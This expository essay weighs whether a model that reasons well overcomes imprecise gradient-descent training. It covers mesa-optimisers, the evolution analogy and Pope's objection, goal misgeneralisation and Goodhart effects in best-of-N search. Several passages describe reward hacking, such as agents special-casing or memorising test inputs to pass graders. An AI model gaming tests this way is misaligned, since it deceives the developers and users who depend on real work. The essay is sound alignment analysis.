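# Whether Imperfect Training Still Sets the Goals of a Model That Reasons Well

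## How training and reasoning each optimise

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two kinds of optimisation can shape its answers. Training automatically adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it outputs. When the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but it can still write out long reasoning, compare plans and discard the bad ones before it answers. Training is imprecise, and researchers disagree about how much this matters once a model reasons well.

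### How training changes the weights

The standard method of training is gradient descent. Developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad, and then look for weights that make it low. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark with the help of a ball: put it down, let it roll a little, stop it, repeat. In symbols, each step makes the change

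θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂L/∂θᵢ

where θᵢ is one weight, L is the loss, ∂L/∂θᵢ is the slope of the loss in the direction of that weight, and ε (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. Measuring the slope on all the data is expensive, so each step normally uses a small random sample, which makes the slope noisy.

Gradient descent settles in a local minimum, where every small change to the network's weights raises the loss, though other weights might give a lower loss. It also fits any pattern that lowers the loss, including misleading ones. In Hanada's example, several of the dog photographs show huskies in snow, so a network can lower its loss by treating snow as a sign of dogs.

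Language models first learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. It needs no model answers to copy, only a grader that scores what the model produces. The field's vocabulary comes from robotics and games, but it carries over easily, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains: the "state" is the text so far, the "action" is the next token, and the "policy", the rule that gives each action a probability, is the model itself. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the basic update, the policy gradient, as

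∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁; θ) · R(y) ]

Here x is the question, y is the model's whole attempt, yₜ is its t-th token, π is the probability the model gives that token, and R(y) is the reward for the attempt. J is the average reward, which training tries to raise. The same R(y) multiplies every term in the sum, so a reward for a correct answer reinforces the steps that helped, the steps that did nothing and the decision to stop writing alike.

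The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used a refinement of this method to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran code against test cases. Each attempt then received an "advantage", which is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. In an early version, R1-Zero, the reward covered only the correctness of the answer and its format. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative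 approaches, although neither was rewarded directly.

### How a finished model reasons

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It works because every new token depends on all the text before it. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) formally defines the state at each step as the question plus everything the model has generated so far. Once the model has written that a formula fails for negative numbers, continuations that repair the formula become more likely, even though the model's weights have not changed.

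Text from outside can have the same effect. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, could pick up a task from an instruction or a few examples in its prompt, such as English sentences beside their French translations. They named this in-context learning and described it as the "inner loop" of a process whose outer loop is training. They left open whether the model learns the task from scratch or recognises it from training.

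An agent is a model that can use tools, so its own actions determine what it learns next. In the coding example in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026), the agent searches documentation and runs code, and the resulting pages and error messages join its transcript and inform its next action. Wu and colleagues separate this evidence from the reward. An error message can guide the agent as it works, but the score used to update its weights may never appear in the transcript.

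*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that learning inside the context may differ in speed, updating procedure and biases from the algorithm that set the weights. Although gradient descent moves by small local steps, a model trained by it need not be limited to thinking in such steps.

### The 2019 definitions

The usual vocabulary for an optimiser that produces another optimiser comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. By this definition, the designer of a bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap is not, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

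"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, the *base optimiser*, and the criterion by which it selects weights the *base objective*. If the trained network itself runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses in that search is its *mesa-objective*. The paper also defines a *behavioural objective*, the objective an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

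Plainer words will serve here. The outer optimiser is the base optimiser, and the training objective is the base objective. The inner optimiser is the trained model when, with its weights fixed, it searches for outputs or plans that score well by some standard. This is looser than "mesa-optimiser", since it includes search that the model carries out in written text and does not require an explicit objective somewhere in the network. (Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, can run an optimisation algorithm internally, as von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, found on synthetic data.)

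Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of why training might produce a searcher at all. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still open. The optimisation that reaches each task is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

where P is the total that training can supply, x is the search that the finished model does on each task, f(x) is what training must spend to build a model capable of that search, and N is the number of different tasks, each of which needs its own policy. Suppose that every bit of search costs ten bits of training. With 5 tasks, a bit of search takes 2 bits of ready-made skill away from each task and gives back 1, so training does better to install fixed habits. With 1,000 tasks it takes away a hundredth of a bit and gives back 1. Varied work thus favours a model that searches for itself.

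### A schematic of the reasoning model

A simple schematic helps locate the disagreement. In it, θ stands for the model's weights and c for its context, which is all of its current input: instructions, files, tool results and its own reasoning so far. The model repeats three steps.

- It proposes candidate plans, with probabilities that depend on θ and c.
- It ranks them by a score, S(plan; θ, c).
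- It halts when a stopping rule, T(θ, c), tells it to submit, give up or ask for help.

Whatever the model writes or receives on each pass becomes part of c for the next.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program. The weights influence which repairs the model thinks of, how heavily it counts a possible side effect against a repair, and how much it checks before submitting. The context can alter each of these too. An error message can lead the model to a repair it had not considered, an instruction to leave the file format alone lowers the score of some repairs, and a note that the matter is urgent makes the model stop checking sooner. But the context acts only through the weights θ, which determine how the model interprets the word "urgent".

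Wu and colleagues built a task in which the ideal T is computable. Their agent must guess a hidden value. It can consult tools first, but each use reduces the eventual reward, and answering ends the episode. The best policy compares the value of answering now with the discounted value of consulting further. In ordinary work the ideal T can seldom be computed, so a model has to judge how much reasoning is enough from its training and the prompt. Developers also cap the length of reasoning. DeepSeek cut off R1-Zero's attempts at 32,768 tokens, and later at 65,536.

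The schematic describes what a model does, not how it is structured internally. One network does all three jobs, and S may never exist as a number inside it.

### Four objectives in one repair job

The word "objective" can mean at least four things in the invoicing example.

| Objective | Meaning | In the invoicing example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | What the developers want the model to achieve | Repairs that work, including in cases that nobody tested |
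| Training objective | The loss or reward that training computes | The share of past repair attempts that passed their tests |
| Prompt goal | The goal stated in the instructions | "Fix the rounding error and leave the file format alone" |
| Effective objective | The standard that best predicts which options the model's reasoning prefers | Perhaps a correct program, perhaps passing tests, perhaps a repair that looks finished |

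Suppose the program comes with three tests. One patch corrects the rounding, and another recognises the three test invoices and prints the expected totals. Both pass, so a grader that only runs the tests rewards them equally, but the prompt goal favours the first. If the model has thought of both, its preference between them is evidence about its effective objective. This is close to the 2019 concept of a behavioural objective, because an observer has to infer it from the model's choices.

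Tests are the usual grader for this kind of work, and it is well documented that they can fail to capture what was intended. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes building graders from real bug fixes, using tests that must fail on the broken program and pass on the repaired one. Tests that meet this requirement can still accept a wrong repair or reject a correct one. Some test suites in the team's data accepted only output that reproduced a typographical error.

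In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap between passing visible tests and meeting a specification. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests of single features. Hidden tests checked combinations of those features that the specification already required. Agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests and often much lower on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

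Zhao and colleagues seem too quick to treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that some of them could not build the full system, whatever they preferred. The agents' context also presented the visible tests as the target, so a preference for passing them could have come from c as easily as from θ. Lack of skill is a less plausible explanation for the memorising compiler, but even there the score alone does not show whether the preference came from c or θ.

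### Three meanings of "weak"

People on both sides of the dispute call gradient descent a weak or imprecise optimiser. They can mean that it learns little from each attempt, that it stops far from the best reachable score, or that it fails to give the model the objective it is scored on. A training process can have one of these faults without the others.

Reinforcement learning learns little from each attempt. Morris and colleagues point out that a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, so 16 attempts at a question yield at most 16 bits, even if each runs to thousands of tokens. Yet by adjusting only 13 parameters with reinforcement learning, they raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked answers reached 83%. Their explanation is that the few bits contain little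 noise, because features of an attempt that lead to reward keep recurring with it, while irrelevant variation cancels out.

Training can stop far from the best reachable score for several known reasons. Hubinger and colleagues note that local search may never find a good algorithm if all the similar algorithms perform badly, because no path of steady improvement leads to it. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where every attempt at a hard question may fail. DeepSeek's formula compares each attempt with the group's average, so if all 16 attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from the question. Success can also narrow the search. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) identifies "diversity collapse" as a critical drawback of the basic policy gradient, in which the model's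 outputs grow more alike and leave fewer alternatives to learn from.

An outer optimiser can fail to install its objective even when the training score is perfect. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors of mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines as keeping one's capabilities in a new setting while pursuing a goal other than the training objective. In one experiment, a game-playing agent trained with a coin always at the end of the level kept running to the end after the coin had moved. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under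 Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to a language model, using a reward that tracked both the correct answer and its position among the options. The model's reasoning could support the correct answer even when it chose the letter that training had rewarded.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that such cases are strong evidence about capable models. Many of the examples involve very simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys and neglect the chests they open, and any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. This is a fair point about understanding, and it matters for how a model reads a badly worded prompt, but it doesn't settle whether that understanding governs S.

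The claim that good reasoning makes imprecise training unimportant assumes that training either learns little per attempt or stops short of the best score, faults that search at the time of use can make up for. It also assumes that training installed a suitable objective or that the prompt can supply one. Opponents of the claim need to show only that training failed to install the objective, and they can accept that reasoning finds plans that training never would have found.

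Some argue that a model which reasons well enough will find good plans for the goal in its prompt, however crudely gradient descent set its weights, so the flaws in training no longer matter. Others argue that the weights also determine how the model scores plans and when it stops, so better reasoning serves whatever effective objective imperfect training produced.

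## The argument that strong reasoning makes imprecise training unimportant

The argument rests on three premises. In the terms of the people who hold it:

1. Gradient descent is a crude way to build a reasoner. It changes the weights in small local steps and learns little from each attempt.
2. A crude process can still produce a good searcher. The finished model can compare plans, take in evidence and correct its mistakes while its weights stay fixed.
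3. Once a model searches well, the quality of its plans depends mainly on the search. It can reach plans that never came up in training.

If all three are true, the weakness of training is a poor guide to how hard the trained model will optimise. People draw opposite conclusions from this. The alarming one is that clumsy training doesn't guarantee a clumsy and therefore harmless model, because the model may do its own optimising, and do it well. The reassuring one is that competent reasoning makes up for the errors that training left behind, because the model correctly interprets the goal the user states in the prompt and finds a way to achieve it through a good enough search.

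Suppose training rewarded some sloppy repairs, so that the model's first idea for fixing the invoicing program is usually a bad one. On the reassuring view this hardly matters, since the model can run the program, see the wrong total and try another idea. On the alarming view this persistence is a problem, because a model whose real goal is to pass tests will be just as persistent in finding some way to pass them.

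*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* challenges the premise that training produces a searcher at all, arguing that gradient descent should have difficulty finding looping optimisation algorithms. The essay grants that a variant of gradient descent has appeared inside simplified one-layer transformers, but only after training on very particular problems. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of search hidden inside the network, but it is much weaker for a model that reasons in text. There, the loop comes from outside the network because each token is fed back in as input, so the weights only have to supply one good step at a time.

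### A slow process that made fast learners

The best-known case for the alarming conclusion is an analogy with human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are its most prominent users. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* sets out the parallel before opposing it. Natural selection is the outer algorithm, which edits the brain by way of the genome. The brain is the inner algorithm, which takes in sensations and sends out commands to the muscles. In deep reinforcement learning, gradient descent takes the place of selection and the trained model takes the place of the brain. (*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, treats this kind of nesting as a pattern common to many systems.)

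The analogy with evolution contains two separate claims. The first is that natural selection, a very slow process, produced brains that learn quickly, and human abilities then grew far faster than selection could have built them. The second is that people mostly don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness, which is what selection favours. This fitness is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves behind, including copies carried by relatives. In Yudkowsky's example, high-calorie food went along with fitness in the ancestral environment, but humans ended up preferring ice cream, which did not exist there, lacks the micronutrients that used to come with food, and only resembles the sugar, salt and fat that were once scarce.

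Soares combines the two claims in a forecast called the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that had kept it well behaved stop working at the same time. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* quotes his prediction that the system's alignment properties will be "revealed to be shallow, and to fail to generalize".

Critics complain that the argument relies too heavily on one comparison, with human evolution. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work has drawn accusations that it will destroy the world, looked for evidence in the book and found vague theoretical arguments illustrated by long parables and analogies. The analogy with evolution can show that an outcome is possible, but a single case can't show how often it happens.

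It isn't obvious that human evolution went badly for the outer objective. There are about 8 billion humans and perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so by a simple count the genes of the cleverer species have done very well. Defenders of the analogy can answer that birth rates in rich countries have fallen below replacement, and that a high count so far doesn't prove people were aiming for one. The second answer seems logically right to me, but the argument then depends on what people aim for, which counting descendants doesn't measure.

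### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities rose sharply and attributes the rise to culture. In most species, each generation learns for billions of steps, but almost everything it learned is lost when it dies. Only slight changes in the genome carry over. Human culture lets each generation pass part of its learning to the next, which in machine-learning terms gives the young better training data.

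The size of the effect can be estimated by comparing how many learning steps brains and evolution take. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope thinks the true figure is probably higher, because a brain update is likely to gather more information than an evolutionary one. This jump in speed did not require individual brains to improve suddenly. Their abilities could rise smoothly for a long time while nearly all of their learning was lost, and the jump came when culture began to preserve some of it.

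Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to stop. They put most of their computing power into one long training run, and the results stay in the weights. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so the outer search over designs used little computing power compared with the run itself. A well-known method gave its inner learning loop 10 to 40 times more computation than its outer loop, but later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

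To get a jump by the same mechanism as the human one, in Pope's view, a developer would have to do three things:

- deliberately build an obvious inner optimiser whose own loss makes no mention of human values or objectives, much as the brain's reward circuitry makes no mention of genetic fitness;
- give it roughly billions of times more optimisation power than the outer optimiser;
- let it run without supervision, limits or intervention, as evolution does not step in when a person's learning leads away from having children.

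Pope compares this to fitting cars with landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from the explosions.

The objection also applies to the claim about aim. The usual account treats ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment, so eating ice cream looks like a trained system going wrong in a new setting. Pope replies that a modern human is a fresh brain trained on different data. It is unsurprising that two training runs on different data gave different results, and neither involved a finished system changing its behaviour when it met new inputs.

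None of this excludes rapid progress. Pope suggests that AI systems could speed it up by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data that give them useful abilities. Pope considers the second riskier, because feedback between a model and its own data could move the model away from human values, and current models get their values and goals much more from data than from architecture. This makes Pope's position hard to use in support of the claim that strong reasoning makes imprecise training unimportant. If the training data largely determine a model's values, errors in training matter a great deal, however well the model reasons.

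### The replies to Pope

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the three conditions are far too strict, because an inner optimiser can cause trouble if the outer optimiser fails to control it. It need not be deliberate, obvious or billions of times stronger than training. Mowshowitz was also not much reassured by the idea that modern humans are fresh training runs, because it implies that a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its data and training conditions, which developers will keep changing.

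Pope answered that the conditions apply only to a sharp left turn with the same cause as the human one, and were never meant to list every way an AI could acquire bad goals. That is a fair reading of the original post, but it limits the objection's scope. The game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level after the coin had moved had no billionfold advantage over its training process. It had an ordinary reward that fitted two goals equally well. Some defenders of the analogy likewise argue that the trouble with evolution was that traits selected in one environment had different results in another, not that evolution had little control over each neuron.

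On the speed of progress, the disagreement comes down to how surprising the human jump would be without some general tendency behind it. Let G be the hypothesis that optimisers which produce other optimisers generally cause such jumps, and H the fact that humans had one. Then

odds of G after H = odds of G before H × P(H | G) / P(H | not G)

According to Pope, Soares takes P(H | G) to be near 1 and P(H | not G) to be near 0, which makes the human case strong evidence for G. Pope thinks the waste of lifetime learning is enough to explain the jump, which puts P(H | not G) near 1 as well. If someone starts out giving G a 20% chance, the human case raises that to about 83% if P(H | not G) is 5%, but leaves it at 20% if P(H | not G) is 100%. A reader who is unsure of the history and puts P(H | not G) at 50% ends up at about 33%.

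The history of the jump in human abilities is also disputed. Many animals pass on learning by teaching and imitation. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the cortex fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another do so, which looks like a good channel for copying a parent's skills. Critics ask why this channel, if it already existed, did not lead to rapid progress earlier. Perhaps culture began a separate search process that led to fire, symbolic language and the division of labour. That process might have started with a small lucky discovery rather than a better channel for passing on skills. In that case, nobody understands the jump well enough to rule out a similar one in AI.

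Pope replies that other species' channels are full and give each generation a fixed head start. Human culture keeps growing, so lifetime learning adds to the rate of progress as well as to its starting point. On this account, the human jump required unused learning, but it may also have required language, a suitable environment and much else. This reply deals well with the lucky discovery if the discovery worked by releasing learning that had previously gone to waste. It is weaker against the suggestion that culture searched in a new way, because a new kind of search could find large gains without a reserve of unused learning. The human case therefore deserves some weight as evidence that sudden gains are possible, but much less than Soares gives it.

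### Whether chain of thought restores the analogy

Pope wrote in April 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning to produce very long chains of thought. A commenter under the post later asked whether long reasoning on hard problems now more or less meets the three conditions. Another commenter, who hadn't fully worked through the comparison, gave two reasons to think it doesn't. First, training can change a model's weights in response to what its reasoning contains, whereas evolution can't write an organism's experiences into its offspring's genes. Second, each time a model reasons, it starts with whatever its weights already represent about human values.

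The policy gradient bears out the first reason, since it reinforces the reasoning in a successful attempt along with the answer. The numbers are also far from Pope's. If one token counts as one inner step, a human generation's 1.2 billion updates come to about 37,000 times the length at which DeepSeek first cut off R1-Zero's attempts. The comparison is rough, since a token of reasoning changes the context and a brain update changes the brain, and agents that work for days would narrow the gap. (Whether reasoning improves answers more than training does is a matter for measurement, and step counts don't settle it.)

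The condition about supervision comes closest to being met. A model's weights stay fixed while it works on a task, so the outer optimiser can't correct it until a later round of training. Developers can still read the reasoning, limit its length or stop the run. Long reasoning therefore restores part of the analogy, because the model can search a good deal between corrections, but it doesn't restore the huge amount of wasted learning that Pope uses to explain the human jump.

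### How hard and toward what

Suppose, then, that the three premises are true and the trained model searches very well. What it searches for is still open. A small calculation with the invoicing program makes this plain. Let each patch the model thinks of have a 5% chance of being a real repair and a 5% chance of being a trick that recognises the three test invoices. The other 90% fail the tests. If the model considers a single patch, it has a 5% chance of finding a real repair. If it considers 50 independent ones, the chance of finding at least one is

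1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The chance of finding at least one trick is also 92%. With the same amount of search, a model whose effective objective favours real repairs will therefore submit a real repair 92% of the time, and a model whose objective favours the trick will submit the trick 92% of the time. The extra search has made each model better at achieving its objective, so in the second model it has made the fault in training matter more.

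This also shows that reasoning can correct poor first ideas left by training, but not an error in the standard the model uses to judge them. More search helps with poor ideas because the model can recognise and drop them. A model that prefers the trick, however, checks its work against the same faulty standard, so it can check fifty times and find nothing wrong.

The alarming conclusion has the same gap. A weak outer optimiser may produce a strong searcher, which is a good reason not to count on weakness for safety but no reason to think the searcher has the wrong objective. That claim needs evidence about what training installs, and the example of evolution was supposed to provide it. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue on this dispute, one speaker predicts that the outer loss will "bear no resemblance to the inner goals" of a superintelligence. The other, Simplicia, objects that people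 train deep learning systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. Simplicia's point counts against the idea that outer optimisation can't shape inner behaviour at all. But the agent trained to reach doors in a maze where every door was red would also succeed at its task if it had learned to reach red things.

### Whether the prompt can supply the goal

The reassuring conclusion depends on a missing premise, and a natural candidate is that the model follows its prompt. If it does, the search has the target the user chose.

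A prompt is only text, though, and a model can continue it in many ways. A model that merely predicts documents might reasonably follow a report of a rounding error with a second bug report, or imitate a programmer who argues that the error doesn't matter. Developers use further training to make models carry out requests. Pope lists instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, among the techniques for making models behave as intended. Following the prompt is therefore one of the things a model has to learn from imprecise training. Like everything else in the context, the prompt affects the ranking of plans only through the weights.

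A model still depends on its training when a user adds more instructions. An instruction such as "do what I mean, not just what the tests check" will often help, but the model must use the same trained weights to interpret it and to decide how much it counts against everything else.

So the claim that imprecise training is unimportant is too strong, but a more modest version can still be defended, in which training may be imprecise about nearly everything else provided that it reliably instils the disposition to do what the prompt asks. Almost every task a developer sets comes with a prompt, so this disposition gets far more practice than any single skill. It is also simpler to learn, because one habit of reading the request and working toward it can replace thousands of separate habits for different tasks. Similarly, in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, varied tasks favour a model that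 does its own search. A model with this disposition can also use its reasoning to fill gaps in its knowledge, correct bad first guesses and even work around careless wording in the request.

On most training tasks, doing what the prompt asks also satisfies the grader, so the reward reinforces both "do what the user wants" and "do what will score well". A model could learn either, or some mixture that shifts with the setting. Users also leave a lot unsaid in real prompts. Someone who writes "Fix the rounding error and leave the file format alone" hasn't mentioned special-casing the tests, how to weigh a slower program against a more exact one, or how many old invoices to check before stopping. A capable model can usually work out what the user would want in each case. Whether it acts on that answer depends on its effective objective, and only tasks where the user's wishes and a high score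 require different actions can reveal that objective.

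## The reply that training sets what the reasoning aims at

People who give this reply argue that training still shapes a model's search, however good the search is, because the trained weights (θ in the schematic) play a part in every step.

### Where training enters the reasoning

Suppose the model has to interpret the instruction "Fix the rounding error and leave the file format alone." An exact repair might need a third decimal place in each saved total, and it's unclear whether that counts as changing the format. Only a careful reader would notice the problem. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes AI assistants as language models simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits strongly influence how they behave. If that is right, training influences how a model reads every instruction by shaping the character that reads it. Anthropic's *Persona selection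 model* leaves open whether later training also gives a model goals that don't belong to the character.

The model also needs plans to compare, and training can change which ones it thinks of even without rewarding a bad one. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) used coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a standing instruction that encouraged it to pass the tests even by special-casing, which it did in 28% of its attempts. They discarded those attempts and trained the model only on honest solutions, with the encouragement removed from the prompt. The model then special-cased tests more often on new problems of the same type, but it did so less often when the encouragement stayed in the training prompt.

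The reasoning that came before the honest answers probably explains this. Half of it mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Training reinforced that reasoning together with the answers. *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming* reports that the opposite change to the prompts reduces such behaviour, again without changing the reward. The first experiment confirmed its effect only on this kind of problem, and the researchers don't think it explains why leading models hack rewards. It is also unclear whether the model merely thought of special-casing more often or had come to prefer it. Still, training made the model worse even though every outcome was graded correctly.

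Once the model has generated several possible repairs, it has to score them and sometimes choose between aims. If past graders checked the totals but never opened the saved files, exact totals earned reward even when the format was wrong. A model could easily learn from this to put exactness first, although nobody decided that it should. The prompt counters that priority, and the weights determine how strongly. Training also affects when the model stops, since rewarding an attempt reinforces the amount of checking that preceded it.

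None of this shows that training's influence is large or harmful, and a clear prompt could outweigh most of it. But an error in training can reach the final plan in several ways.

### Search on a flawed score

A small model shows how much damage a flawed score can do as the search gets stronger. Let each candidate plan have a true value, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The searcher can't see the true value. It sees only

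score = true value + error

where the errors are independent of the true values and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The searcher considers N candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12. The highest of 10 normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. True value accounts for 1 of the 1.25 in variance, so on average four fifths of a high score is true value and one fifth is error. The best of 10 candidates therefore has an average true value of about 1.38, and its score is on average about 0.34 too high. For the best of 1,000, the figures are about 2.90 and 0.72.

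The overestimate has doubled, but the extra search has still helped a great deal, because very high scores come more often from good plans than from lucky errors. Searching with a perfect score would have found a plan worth 3.24, so the flaw loses about a tenth of the possible gain, and this fraction stays the same however many plans are searched. Searching 1,000 plans with the flawed score is about as good as searching a little over 300 with a perfect one. If all the errors left by training were like this, the people who say that reasoning makes up for them would be right.

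Two changes to the errors give very different results. In the first, the normal errors remain, but one candidate in 1,000 also gets a huge undeserved bonus. The bonuses vary so much in size that the largest one decides which plan is chosen, whatever that plan is worth. In the second, there are no bonuses, but the score counts only a plan's benefit and ignores a harm that grows by an average of 1.5 units for every unit of benefit.

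| Candidates considered | Normal errors only | Rare huge bonuses as well | Ignored harm as well as normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.36 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.03 | −1.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.07 | −1.45 |

*Average true value of the chosen plan. In the last column, true value means benefit minus harm.*

When bonuses are rare, search helps at first because a small sample seldom contains one. A sample of 1,000 candidates contains at least one bonus about 63% of the time, and the searcher then ends up with a plan no better than average. At 10,000 candidates, nearly all the benefit of searching is gone.

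Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of the contrast. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.) They accept only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t, and then raise t. When the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, the average true value of the accepted candidates grows without limit, provided that true value itself has no upper bound. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors it falls back to the average of all candidates:

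E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

where V is true value and X is the error. An extreme score is then almost always the result of one extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the measure can even become negatively correlated with the goal.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, networks trained to score text, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but they expect real errors to depend on true value, and their favourable theorems assume independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect as long as both the goal and the error have light tails.

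For answers that are simply right or wrong, light tails give less protection. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, let right and wrong answers each have normally distributed scores. Suppose that right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. Then the best of a few answers is usually right, and the best of very many is usually wrong, because the most extreme scores come from the more variable group. The turning point comes at roughly

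n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead, it is about 7. A modest change in how a model misjudges wrong answers can thus make a long search harmful almost from the start.

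Experiments with robot-control models show both patterns. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used a flawed grader to choose among candidate actions. Across all 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect grader. But in one group of human-safety tasks, increasing the number from 30 to 75 lowered the safe completion rate from 82% to 70% and raised safety violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out that group because it showed the problem clearly, so the result doesn't indicate how often the problem occurs.

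The ignored harm in the table can make the result worse even without unusual tails, depending on how it relates to the benefit. If the two are unrelated, more search leaves the harm at its average level. If each unit of benefit brings half a unit of harm, more search still improves the result. If it brings more than one unit, more search makes the result worse. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) concludes that a substitute for the true reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise, but adds that its strict definitions weaken this conclusion and that limited optimisation may be safer.

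Whether training errors cancel out therefore depends on their kind. Noise that differs from plan to plan does little harm to a model that searches well. An omission in the grader is more worrying, because it affects every attempt in the same direction and so doesn't cancel out. For example, if the grader never opens the saved files, thousands of attempts train the model to ignore the file format.

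### Christiano and Turner on what selection produces

Even if the reward were known exactly, people would disagree about how closely a trained model's aims follow it. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that reinforcement learning generally won't produce an agent whose main aim is reward, meaning one that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin is probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and throw it away, without necessarily making it care about the button that delivers the reward.

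Turner rejects the objection that training, because it selects for reward, should produce agents that pursue reward. He argues that selecting for something need not produce agents that pursue it, and that natural selection for genetic fitness did not produce organisms that pursue genetic fitness. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as clean floors.

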